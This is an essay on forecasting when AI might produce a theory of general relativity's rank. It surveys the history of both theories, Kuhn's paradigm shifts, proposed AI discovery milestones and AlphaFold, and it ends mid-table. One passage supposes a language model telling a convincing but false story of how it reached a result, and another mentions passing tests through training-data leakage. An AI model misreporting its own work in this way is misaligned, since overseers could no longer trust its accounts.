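# Forecasting When AI Could Produce a Theory Like General Relativity or Quantum Mechanics, and Testing Such Forecasts

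## What makes general relativity and quantum mechanics a special kind of breakthrough?

Modern physics rests on two theories, general relativity and quantum mechanics. In 1915, Albert Einstein completed general relativity, which describes gravity, space and time. In the mid-1920s, several European physicists worked out quantum mechanics, which describes matter and light at the scale of atoms. Both theories replaced concepts that physicists had relied on since Isaac Newton. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now use them, especially general relativity, as a benchmark when they ask whether and when an AI system could produce a theory of that rank. Understanding this question requires knowing what these theories did that most good physics does not, and what makes a forecast testable.

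### What the two theories claim

In Newton's physics, space is fixed, time runs at the same rate for everyone, and gravity is a force that pulls all masses toward one another. Einstein gave this picture up in two steps. The first, special relativity (1905), dealt with motion and light. Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light waves needed a medium, which they called the ether, just as sound needs air. If the Earth moved through the ether, light's travel time should vary with direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this variation and found none, as Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and that all of them measure the same speed of light in a vacuum. It follows that observers moving relative to one another must disagree about lengths and durations,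 and the theory doesn't need an ether.

General relativity extended this to gravity. Its central claim, as the physicist Steven Weinberg put it in The New York Review of Books in 1998, is that gravitation is a curvature in space-time, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. Mass and energy curve the space-time around them, and a planet follows the straightest possible path through the curved region rather than being pulled off course by a force. The results agree with Newton's almost exactly in everyday conditions, but differ where gravity is strong or measurements are very precise. For example, Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. After astronomers account for the pull of the other planets, Newton's theory leaves about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. General relativity predicts this remaining shift without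 being adjusted to fit it.

Quantum mechanics replaced classical physics (Newton's mechanics and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity, magnetism and light) as the basic account of atoms. In classical physics, energy varies continuously and a particle has a definite position and speed at every moment. In quantum mechanics, a mathematical object called the wave function describes the particle, and physicists can use it to calculate only the probabilities of different measurement results. An electron bound in an atom can have only certain energies. The light from hot gases is evidence for this, because it comes in sharp lines of particular colours, each matching a jump between two allowed energies. Under classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus should spiral inward, radiating a continuous range of colours, and atoms should not last. Niels Bohr explained the lines of hydrogen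 with early quantum ideas in 1913. After 1925, as Weinberg notes, physicists could explain the spectrum of any atom.

### A problem, a formula and a change of concepts

The word "discovery" covers at least three different achievements. A physicist can solve a problem that colleagues have already posed in terms everyone accepts, find a formula that fits a body of measurements, or change the concepts people use to pose problems.

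Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, a review of AI in physics. They distinguish new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion count as new laws, and general relativity as a new framework. They warn that the classes are rough, and their own examples show this. The Schwarzschild metric, which describes space-time around a spherical mass, is technically one particular solution of Einstein's equations, yet it brought black holes into physics. They list the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of elementary particles, among the new laws, but a particle physicist could reasonably dispute that.

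Max Planck's radiation formula is a useful case because it passed through all three stages. The problem came first. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff argued that the radiation inside a closed cavity at a uniform temperature depends only on temperature and wavelength, whatever the walls consist of. There had to be a universal function relating the three, and nobody knew what it was. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed one. For frequency f and temperature T, with a and b as constants that experiment had to supply, the energy density was

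u = a f³ / e^(bf/T)

This agreed well with the measurements of the time. Then experimenters in Berlin pushed further into the infrared and found that it failed there.

Planck (1920), in *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory*, his Nobel lecture, described the repair. He was working with a quantity R that expresses how the entropy of a small oscillator responds to changes in its energy (R is the reciprocal of the second derivative of entropy with respect to energy). Wien's law amounted to the statement that R is proportional to the energy. The new infrared data showed R proportional to the square of the energy. Planck added the two terms together, so that one dominates at low energies and the other at high ones, and the algebra then leads to

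u = a f³ / (e^(bf/T) − 1)

Planck presented this formula on 19 October 1900. It differs from Wien's law only by the "− 1", which has little effect at high frequencies but a large one at low frequencies, and it fitted the data across the whole range. But it was still a fit, and Planck said in his Nobel lecture that even if it proved perfectly accurate, it would have only the limited value of a "happily chosen interpolation formula".

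So Planck looked for a physical interpretation of his formula, and eight weeks later he had a derivation. It used Ludwig Boltzmann's idea that entropy measures the number of ways, W, a state can arise, with S = k log W. To make these ways countable, Planck divided the total energy of his oscillators into equal finite portions of size hf, where h was a new constant of nature, and counted the ways of distributing them. The formula follows only if h is not zero. The derivation could also be checked against evidence from outside the study of radiation, because its constants gave a value of 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units for the elementary electric charge. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later got 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ by counting alpha particles. A formula merely fitted to radiation data would give no reason to expect this agreement, and Planck regarded it as decisive confirmation that his theory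 was useful.

It is less clear whether Planck had changed any concepts by then. The historian Helge Kragh, in Physics World's *Max Planck* (2000), argues that the popular story of a revolution in December 1900 is largely a later reconstruction. Planck recalled the step as "an act of desperation" and, in a letter of 1931, as a purely formal assumption to which he had not given much thought. He never clearly wrote in his papers of 1900 and 1901 that a single oscillator can hold only whole multiples of hf, and he did not accept until about 1908 that the quantum lay beyond classical physics. Kragh also rejects the textbook account in which an obvious failure of classical physics drove Planck to his theory. A classical formula for the same radiation does give an energy density that rises without limit as the frequency increases, but it played no part in Planck's work.

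Einstein already went further in 1905, in a paper that treated light itself as coming in quanta. He described it as "very revolutionary" in a letter to a friend, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) cites. The idea explains why the speed of electrons knocked out of a metal by light depends on the light's colour and not on its intensity. Historians still disagree about how much of this Planck had grasped in 1900. Planck's equation kept the same form from October 1900 onwards, but it went from a fit to data to a derived law to part of a new physics because physicists' understanding of it changed. Nobody can therefore tell from a formula alone, including one produced by a machine, which kind of discovery it represents.

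Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and supposed that objects shorten as they move through it, by just enough to hide its effects. Djajadikerta notes that this at first explained the known data about as well as Einstein's special relativity did. The advantage of Einstein's concepts became clear later, when physicists used them to reach new results, beginning with the equivalence of mass and energy.

The route to general relativity was also unlike Planck's. In a 1919 article that appears in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein called relativity a "theory of principle", meaning one that starts from observed general properties of phenomena and deduces formulae from them, without first supposing hidden constituents. Shalyt and colleagues emphasize this. On their account, Einstein settled on principles, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then turned to observation, rather than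 building general relativity from the data on Mercury. A great theory can therefore begin with a curve that fits the data or with hardly any new data, which makes it harder to say in advance what an AI system on its way to one would look like.

### Normal science and paradigm shifts

The usual vocabulary for such changes comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "normal science" for research that builds on past achievements that a scientific community accepts as its foundation. Such an achievement is a "paradigm" if it draws a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares normal science to doing a crossword, because the solver has good reason to think that an answer exists and that familiar methods will reach it. Scientists usually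 set aside or explain away anomalies, Kuhn's term for results that do not fit the paradigm. But when enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, propose rivals, and may adopt a new one. This change is a paradigm shift, and Kuhn thought the move from Newton to Einstein might serve as a prototype.

A standard objection is that the great theories of modern physics kept most of what came before them. At speeds far below that of light, Einstein's equations reduce to Newton's. The correction depends on (v/c)², where v is a body's speed and c is the speed of light, and for the Earth in its orbit this is about one part in a hundred million. Weinberg bases the objection on a distinction between the "hard" and "soft" parts of a theory. The hard part is the equations, together with an understanding of what the symbols mean in practice and which phenomena they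 cover. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain why the equations work. Weinberg argues that the soft part changes while the hard part lasts. Physicists no longer believe in Maxwell's ether, but they still use his equations, and students still learn Newtonian mechanics first. He concludes that nothing in the understanding of motion since Newton fits Kuhn's description of a paradigm shift.

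Kuhn anticipated a version of the argument that Newton's laws can be derived from relativity at low speeds. He replied that the resulting equations look like Newton's but their symbols stand for different things, so the derivation changes what the laws are about. For example, Newtonian mass is conserved, while Einsteinian mass can turn into energy.

Much of this dispute is about whether science gets closer to the truth, which a forecaster doesn't need to settle. The two sides largely agree that the concepts changed and that the numbers the old theory got right survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems. General relativity and quantum mechanics can both be called "framework-level theories", meaning theories that replace a field's basic concepts rather than just add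 a result within them. Using this term doesn't require accepting Kuhn's stronger claims, such as the claim that scientists on either side of a revolution lack a common standard for comparing their theories. The standard is still demanding, because a candidate must introduce new concepts and also recover what the old ones got right. As of July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI system that had met a standard of this kind, and their table of discoveries has a question mark in place of AI examples of a new framework.

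### What a forecast needs

A forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule written in advance for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will transform physics" has at best an event. "There is a 10% chance that an AI system will produce a theory of general relativity's rank by the end of 2035" is much better because it adds a date and a probability, but nobody could settle it without a criterion that specifies who judges the theory's rank, whether the theory needs experimental support by 2035 or only has to be published, and whether it counts if a physicist supplied the key idea and the AI did the mathematics. Adding such a criterion turns a stated achievement into a milestone that people can usefully disagree about.

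If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't make the forecast wrong, because unlikely things happen. The usual check is to collect many forecasts from the same person and see whether about one in ten of the 10% events happened. This works for elections and rainfall but is little help with an event that may happen once or never.

Most of the AI systems in these forecasts are built around a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Large models learn from trillions of words. Further training teaches them to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model's knowledge cut-off is the date after which nothing written is in its training data. A present-day model has trained on a century of writing about relativity, so it can explain the theory without having discovered anything. This is why Jeannot (2026), in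 *The Industrialization of Research*, imagines giving an AI only the science available up to 1905, and why Demis Hassabis of the AI company Google DeepMind has proposed a similar test with a cut-off of 1911.

Three things make it hard to forecast framework-level theories and to test those forecasts. First, such theories are rare. Physics has had only a handful since Newton, too few to give a dependable base rate, or past frequency. Second, they are hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial what a Kuhnian revolution is and whether there has ever been one in the strict sense. Third, physicists may take decades to recognise one. According to Times Higher Education, the Nobel committee for physics recommended Planck for the prize in 1908, but the Swedish academy turned him down after learning that there was something unorthodox about his energy elements. His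 formula was then eight years old, and quantum mechanics was some seventeen years away.

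## Which milestones have been proposed for AI scientific discovery?

The best-known target for AI in science is the Nobel Prize, which the Swedish academy refused Planck in 1908. Other proposals define the target by the kind of result an AI system produces, how new its concepts are, whether it solves a particular open problem, or what questions it asks. It helps to compare these milestones by what counts as success, who judges it, how soon anyone could know, and how a system could succeed without having the ability the milestone is meant to test.

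### A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs the research company Sony AI, made the original proposal. Kitano (2016), in *The Day AI Win the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*, argued that well-chosen grand challenges have done a lot for AI research. One precedent was RoboCup, a robot football project from the mid-1990s that aims to beat the World Cup champions with a team of humanoid robots by 2050. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, named the scientific version, whose goal is to build AI systems that autonomously "make major scientific discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050".

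Kitano requires the system to do research largely on its own and make discoveries at scale. It must also choose its own topics and be able to explain why a discovery matters and how it arrived there. The Nobel Prize is only a "symbolic target" that indicates the level of discovery he has in mind. "Turing" in the challenge's name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee has to worry that a candidate might not be a person. He compares such a candidate to Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although nobody knew who he was.

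Taken literally, this is a poor resolution criterion, because a good enough hoax could also worry the committee. The prize rules are another obstacle, because only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, a reprint of an October 2025 Nature feature. Most people therefore talk about discoveries that deserve a prize. For example, the Alan Turing Institute in London has invited researchers to build systems that make "Nobel quality" discoveries "highly autonomously", according to the University of Bath's *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries* (2024).

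This looser version needs someone to decide what deserves a prize. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Nature that he looks for a discovery that is useful, has a large impact and leads to further understanding. None of this requires new basic concepts. Sam Rodriques, who heads the research laboratory FutureHouse and expects a Nobel-worthy AI discovery by 2030, thinks the most promising areas are materials science and the treatment of diseases such as Alzheimer's. Even in physics, the prize is an unreliable sign of a framework-level theory. Einstein's Nobel citation mentions the photoelectric effect but not relativity. A survey question about "Nobel-level" discoveries is therefore ambiguous, because one respondent may picture a new drug and another a new theory of gravity.

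### A new mathematical framework

Shalyt and colleagues distinguish types of discovery that the prize treats as one. Their AI examples of new solutions or capabilities include programs that predict protein shapes or the weather. Under new equations, they list a formula that estimates the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. A program found it by symbolic regression, which searches combinations of mathematical symbols for an expression that fits the data. They also list formulas that language models found for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions. The human examples of new frameworks include calculus and the mathematics of quantum mechanics, but this class still has no AI example.

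To fill that gap, an AI system would have to make successful use of a new principle or invent a new mathematical framework. Success matters because, as Shalyt and colleagues point out, novelty is easy to achieve if the space of possible ideas is large enough. A language model can generate many new axioms, but almost all of them will be useless. Somebody has to judge which ones succeeded, and the classification doesn't specify who or by when.

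Two of the borderline cases that Shalyt and colleagues describe would be difficult for any judge. In one, a program that contains no explicit theory suddenly predicts so much better that the practical gain matches that of a paradigm shift. In the other, AI systems work with a new kind of mathematics that they can't explain to people, so it becomes hard to recognise that a discovery has happened. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that one could perhaps measure how far the new description compresses the facts. They don't decide whether either case would count, though they insist that physics would still need explicit theories that experiments can refute.

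Their own example from mathematics also makes the gap look less clear-cut. Over the centuries mathematicians found many separate formulas for constants such as π and e, which count as solutions. Many of these turned out to be special cases of the theory of continued fractions, which counts as a law. Recently a framework called conservative matrix fields unified them. One of the works they cite for this is *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2024). So an algorithm has already had some part in a new framework, at least outside physics. Whether it deserves an entry in the table depends on how much of the discovery is credited to the machine and how much to the people who used it.

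### A creative and disruptive insight

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) sets the milestone at a "creative and disruptive insight". Someone who read everything people wrote before and after such a discovery would find that its concepts were not present in any appreciable form beforehand and led to significant changes in human affairs afterwards. The paper's main examples are relativity and calculus. It also includes quantum mechanics, because an insight may come from many people over many years.

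They exclude discoveries that came from luck, such as penicillin, or from exhaustive search, for which their example is the periodic table. They argue that calling such a process intelligent would strain the meaning of the word, and that trying every possibility may take too much time and too many resources.

It is hard to say how much luck a discovery can involve and still count. Benrimoh and colleagues allow a chance event to be the starting point of an insight, but not the endpoint. Kitano describes a case that seems to fit. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed, worked out how to make the film reliably, and went on with two colleagues to develop plastics that conduct electricity. But penicillin also began with an accident, a contaminated dish, that a scientist noticed and followed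 up, so it isn't obvious why one of these discoveries should pass and the other fail.

Kitano expects exhaustive search to be the distinguishing feature of an AI scientist. Human scientists choose the hypotheses that look most valuable. In his proposal, the machine would generate and test as many as possible, regardless of their apparent value, and some would turn out to be important. He expects critics to call this inefficient and to say that asking the right question matters more. He replies that early AI researchers also thought brute force would fail at chess, but massive computing and machine learning later proved to be the key in the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

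He concedes that science differs from games. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. Scientific descriptions are often inexact, and testing a hypothesis usually takes slow and expensive experiments. He proposes starting with biomedicine, where many hypotheses share a simple form, such as whether one molecule interacts with another. That seems reasonable for biomedicine but much less promising for framework-level theories, which change the form of the hypotheses themselves. A program that worked through every possible property of the ether would never have reached special relativity, which has no ether.

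A judge who wants to rule out exhaustive search also needs to know how the system reached its result, which can't be determined from the finished theory. An AI system may draft thousands of candidate theories and keep the best one, and Benrimoh and colleagues don't say how many drafts would count as an exhaustive search. They propose a committee of experts in the relevant science, the history of science and AI, mainly to run the Einstein test, in which an AI system tries to reproduce a historical insight from earlier knowledge alone. The committee could judge the answer quickly because the right theory is already known, but a system could also pass because later knowledge had leaked into its training data. For a new insight, the committee would have to wait to see whether it changed human affairs.

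The definition also requires that the concepts were missing earlier, which is hard to show for relativity and the quantum, although Benrimoh and colleagues say a reader could easily show it. Lorentz had already proposed that moving objects shorten, and Planck had introduced energy quanta in his papers of 1900.

### A famous open problem

A simpler approach is to name an unsolved problem. In fundamental physics, the usual choice is quantum gravity, a theory of gravity consistent with quantum mechanics. Physicists have accepted quantum theories of the other three fundamental forces, but not of gravity.

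On 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a milestone for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, to the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing. Altman imagined that a future model, "GPT-8", had figured out quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so, which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on them, though its output still looked like that of an ordinary language model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. He asked whether this would be enough to count as AGI. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

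Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is a fair objection to using the milestone as a test of general intelligence, but it matters less if the question is only whether AI can produce a great theory of physics.

The requirement to tell a story matters more here. Deutsch thinks that human thought is mainly about choosing motivations, and that science starts when someone sees a problem, guesses at explanations, and then criticises and tests them, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. On this view, a system that only answered the question physicists gave it would have skipped an essential part of the work. But language models are trained on many scientists' accounts of their own discoveries, so one could generate a convincing story about a result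 it reached in some other way. Human stories aren't fully reliable either, as Planck's later recollections show. A complete record of the system's work would be better evidence than its story.

Open problems have a clear advantage over historical ones because the system can't have read the answer. In mathematics, success can also be checked quickly. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a computer-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. The article also lists "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the month's results, but physics has no equivalent of a proof checker, and this result had already met with problems.

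The candidate came from Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford University. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a way to turn general relativity into a quantum theory. He reported a finite answer for a process for which the usual approximation gives an infinite one, and he recovered the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. The paper, which appeared on 25 November, acknowledged OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and Altman shared it.

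A day later, Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, argued that the paper did not come close to establishing such a theory. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist, suggested three quick checks for any candidate:

- It should give the right black-hole entropy by counting microscopic states. Chandrasekaran used an older, indirect argument.
- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, under which a change of coordinates makes no physical difference. Chandrasekaran assumed this as an axiom.
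- It should turn into general relativity in the classical limit. Chandrasekaran's argument for this depends on an operator that he never constructed.

Oppenheim also had a group of AI agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21 and concluded that the paper solves only one minor obstacle. Oppenheim had not checked every detail of their work and has a competing theory, so his verdict is not conclusive. Still, critics can raise serious objections to a weak theory within a day, while a good one would have to withstand years of criticism and then be tested by experiment.

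Even if the physics had been right, the paper alone would not have met Altman's conditions, because Chandrasekaran is its only author and readers can't tell from an acknowledgement who chose the problem or had the main idea. If no AI system ever solves quantum gravity, that will also be hard to interpret. Shalyt and colleagues note that the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test, in which case people would fail as well.

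Altman has also used a much weaker standard. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that within a couple of years AI might plausibly make discoveries that "humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). This is hard to judge because nobody can check whether humans would have made the same discovery without AI. Meeting the standard would also be little evidence that AI can build theories, because a tool can meet it without theorizing, as the telescope did when astronomers used it to find Jupiter's moons.

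### Asking the right question

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf had been an excellent student but became a mediocre researcher. He could predict exam questions but struggled to doubt what he had learned. He believes that language models have the same weakness, and that difficult benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam don't expose it because their questions have known answers.

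He would instead reward a model for challenging its own training data, trying bold assumptions that contradict accepted facts, making general proposals from tiny hints, and asking non-obvious questions that open new lines of research. He suggests testing this with a recent discovery the model can't know about, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions. He admits the details are an open problem.

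Wolf's standard excludes some of AI's most famous successes. In 2016, AlphaGo astonished human experts with "move 37" in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Shalyt and colleagues cite the move as evidence that AI has no fundamental limit on creativity. Wolf calls it a top student's answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing Go.

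Part of Wolf's essay is already out of date. He wrote that language models had not created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and Shalyt and colleagues note that it combined techniques from two fields of mathematics. This doesn't meet Wolf's milestone, because Erdős, not the model, posed the question. Wolf expected AI to produce superb proofs soon, but said they would count only if they opened up a new area of research.

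His proposal has two weaknesses as a milestone. A system could ask a million questions, and some would look brilliant in hindsight, so a fair test would have to limit the number or penalise the bad ones. His definition of a paradigm shift also covers much more than framework-level theories in physics, which are far rarer. He thinks paradigm shifts happen once or twice a year and usually win Nobel Prizes, and he counts the gene-editing method CRISPR as one.

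### How AlphaFold scores

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The table compares the milestones and gives AlphaFold's result on each.

| Milestone | Who judges | How soon one could know | How to meet it without the ability | AlphaFold |
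|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel-worthy discovery made autonomously | The Nobel committee, or anyone applying its standards | Often decades, if the prize itself decides | People choose the problem and guide the work | Worthy of a prize, but not autonomous |
| New mathematical framework | No named judge | Once physicists have used it successfully | Produce a new formalism that has no use | Fails: it is a new capability |
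| Creative and disruptive insight | A committee of experts | Quickly for a historical insight, years for a new one | Later knowledge leaks into the training data | Fails: large effects, but no new basic concept |
| Quantum gravity, solved and explained | Physicists | Days for a bad theory, perhaps decades for a good one | A person supplies the main idea and the AI tells a plausible story | Not applicable, though it did succeed on a famous open problem in biology |
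| The right question | Nobody yet, except where the answer is known | Quickly for a withheld discovery, years otherwise | Ask huge numbers of questions | Fails: people had already asked the question |

People disagree most about the first row. The Nature feature treats Hassabis and Jumper's prize as an award for the scientific advances behind an AI system, not for advances the system made. *Editor's view*, a 2026 editorial about what makes a scientist successful, presents AlphaFold as the leading case of AI "rather than human scientists" uncovering truths about nature. Both descriptions are defensible, because Hassabis, Jumper and their colleagues invented the method and the program then produced the structures. But Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, told Nature that an AI scientist would have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run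 and which data to analyse. AlphaFold did none of this, so it doesn't meet Kitano's challenge.

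## How long did general relativity and quantum mechanics take to develop?

Knowing how long physicists took to develop the original theories makes it easier to date these milestones. Einstein took eight years to get from the first key idea of general relativity to its final equations. Quantum mechanics came about 25 years after Planck introduced energy quanta. Both figures depend heavily on the starting point, and physicists spent surprisingly little of the time waiting for data.

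### General relativity, 1905 to 1915

How long special relativity took to develop depends on when you start counting. Einstein recalled in a 1952 letter that five or six weeks passed between the idea for the theory and the finished paper. But Djajadikerta recounts that at sixteen, ten years before he published the theory at 26, Einstein had imagined riding alongside a beam of light and asked what he would see.

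Special relativity left out gravity. Newton's force depends on the distance between two bodies at a given moment, but in special relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. Einstein found a way forward in 1907, while writing a review article. All bodies fall at the same rate because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. Einstein proposed the equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, so someone in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. The historians Janssen and Renn (2015) write in Nature that he told a friend he hoped the new theory would account for Mercury's orbit.

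In 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski recast special relativity as geometry. Observers disagree about the time dt and the distances dx, dy and dz between two nearby events, but they all get the same value for

ds² = c² dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

General relativity builds on this four-dimensional geometry, but Einstein published nothing more on gravity until 1911. According to *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011), he was mainly working on quantum problems, although he later recalled thinking about gravity the whole time. He returned to gravity when he realised that astronomers should be able to observe the Sun's gravity bending starlight. His 1911 paper made this prediction, and over the following year, in Prague, he worked out a theory of gravitational fields that don't change with time.

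By the time Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912, he had concluded that gravity changes the geometry of spacetime. He replaced the fixed coefficients in Minkowski's formula with ten quantities, gᵢₖ, that vary from place to place and together form the metric. He still needed field equations, which relate the metric to the matter present, and he didn't know the mathematics. He told Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who had become a professor of mathematics, "Grossmann, you must help me, otherwise I'll go crazy!" Grossmann searched the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann and others had already developed the theory of curved spaces that Einstein needed. In October Einstein wrote to a colleague that special relativity was child's play compared with this work.

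Late in 1912, Einstein and Grossmann nearly had the answer. In his notebook, Einstein tried setting Rᵢₖ, a measure of curvature that Grossmann had shown him, proportional to Tᵢₖ, which describes the energy and momentum of matter. Together with the conservation of energy and momentum, this equation implies that a cloud of dust has the same density everywhere, so it can't describe even a single star. Einstein corrected the equation for weak fields, and Straumann points out that the result is exactly the weak-field version of the final theory. But it also implied that space is curved even around a weak, unchanging source. Einstein's work in Prague had convinced him that space there must be flat, so he thought the equation failed to reproduce Newton's theory where Newton's theory works. He took three years to realise that this curvature has no noticeable effect on slow bodies.

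Janssen and Renn give another reason in Physics Today (2015). To compare his equations with Newton's, Einstein had to choose a particular kind of coordinates. He treated this choice as a permanent part of the theory, whereas physicists now make it separately for each problem. The equations that remained then failed for a rotating observer, whose centrifugal force he wanted to explain as a form of gravity.

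So in June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a draft theory with different field equations, which hold only in a restricted set of coordinate systems. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso soon calculated that the draft theory explains only 18 of the 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit, and in August Besso warned him that it fails for a rotating observer. Einstein kept the theory anyway. That month he devised the hole argument, which seemed to rule out equations that hold in all coordinate systems. Such equations allow many solutions for the same distribution of matter, so matter apparently wouldn't determine the gravitational field. He realized only after finishing general relativity that these solutions describe the same physical events in different coordinates.

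In September 1915 Einstein checked the rotating case again and found that Besso had been right. He was also worried about competition from David Hilbert, a leading mathematician who had heard him lecture on the draft theory that summer. In November he submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy in three weeks. On 18 November he derived Mercury's 43 seconds of arc, which went quickly because he could adapt his calculation with Besso. On 25 November he presented the final field equations:

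Rᵢₖ − ½ gᵢₖ R = κ Tᵢₖ

This is the modern notation. R is a single number that summarises the curvature at a point, and κ is proportional to Newton's gravitational constant. The term with ½ extends Einstein's 1912 correction for weak fields to all fields.

Straumann concludes that Einstein lost almost three years through an error of judgement. Janssen and Renn think the draft theory helped him build the final one. It had given him the Mercury calculation and a way of handling energy conservation, and he reached the new equations by changing how he defined the gravitational field within the draft theory's formalism. The papers and letters of the time support their account of how he reached the equations, but don't show that the detour was necessary. Someone who had dropped the assumption of flat space in 1912 might have avoided much of it.

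### Quantum mechanics, 1900 to 1927

Physicists spent much of the first decade of quantum theory working out what Planck had done. Einstein proposed light quanta in 1905. In 1906 he showed that Planck's derivation works only if each oscillator's energy is a whole multiple of hf (Duncan and Janssen, *Quantization Conditions, 1900–1927*, 2020). Planck accepted this in 1908 but partly retreated in 1911, when he proposed that oscillators absorb energy continuously and release it only in quanta.

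Bohr explained the lines of hydrogen in 1913 by turning from large collections of oscillators to single atoms. He allowed the electron in hydrogen only those orbits whose angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π. A jump from energy E₁ to a lower energy E₂ then produces light of frequency f, where

hf = E₁ − E₂

Classical physics requires the light to have the same frequency as the orbit. The model dropped this requirement, and many physicists considered that its most radical part.

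Bohr's success gave others a method, which was to add quantum rules to classical orbits and compare the results with measured spectra. In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld generalised Bohr's rule to

∮ p dq = nh

Here q is a coordinate, such as the electron's distance from the nucleus, p is the corresponding momentum, n is a whole number, and the integral covers one period of the motion. This condition allowed elliptical orbits and, with a correction from special relativity, explained the fine structure of hydrogen, a slight splitting of its spectral lines. Physicists still use Sommerfeld's formula, although he derived it without knowing about the electron's spin, and his numbers for angular momentum were all off by one. Passing such a precise test probably helped keep this mistaken picture of the atom in use for another decade.

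Problems with the old quantum theory built up gradually. When physicists calculated how an electric field splits hydrogen's spectral lines, their choice of coordinates did not affect the energies but changed the shapes of the orbits, which makes little sense if the orbits are real. The theory also had trouble with dispersion, the way a material's refraction of light varies with colour. Refraction behaves unusually near the frequencies that a material absorbs, but the supposed orbits had sharply different frequencies. According to *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016), the theory's failure led Max Born to propose a radical programme in 1924. He wanted quantum laws that relate only observable quantities, without speculation about motion inside the atom, but nobody yet had the mathematics for this.

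The mathematics arrived within about a year. Hans Kramers, Born and others had been converting classical formulas for dispersion into quantum ones by replacing derivatives with differences between pairs of states. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg extended this approach and represented the electron's motion by arrays of numbers, with one entry for each pair of states. The order in which one multiplies two such arrays matters. Born recognised them as matrices, which mathematicians already knew, and with Pascual Jordan he derived

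pq − qp = h/2πi

where p is momentum, q is position and i is the square root of −1. In classical physics the right-hand side is zero. Erwin Schrödinger developed wave mechanics in late 1925 and early 1926, and it obeys the same relation. In 1927 Heisenberg interpreted the relation through his uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum.

### How the answer changes with the starting point

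Recent papers on AI give different figures for how long general relativity took to develop. Shalyt and colleagues write that Einstein "chewed on relativity for a decade", while Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, puts Einstein's search for the general theory at seven years. Counting from other starting points gives a much wider range.

| Starting point | General relativity, to November 1915 | Quantum mechanics, to Heisenberg's 1925 paper |
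|---|---|---|
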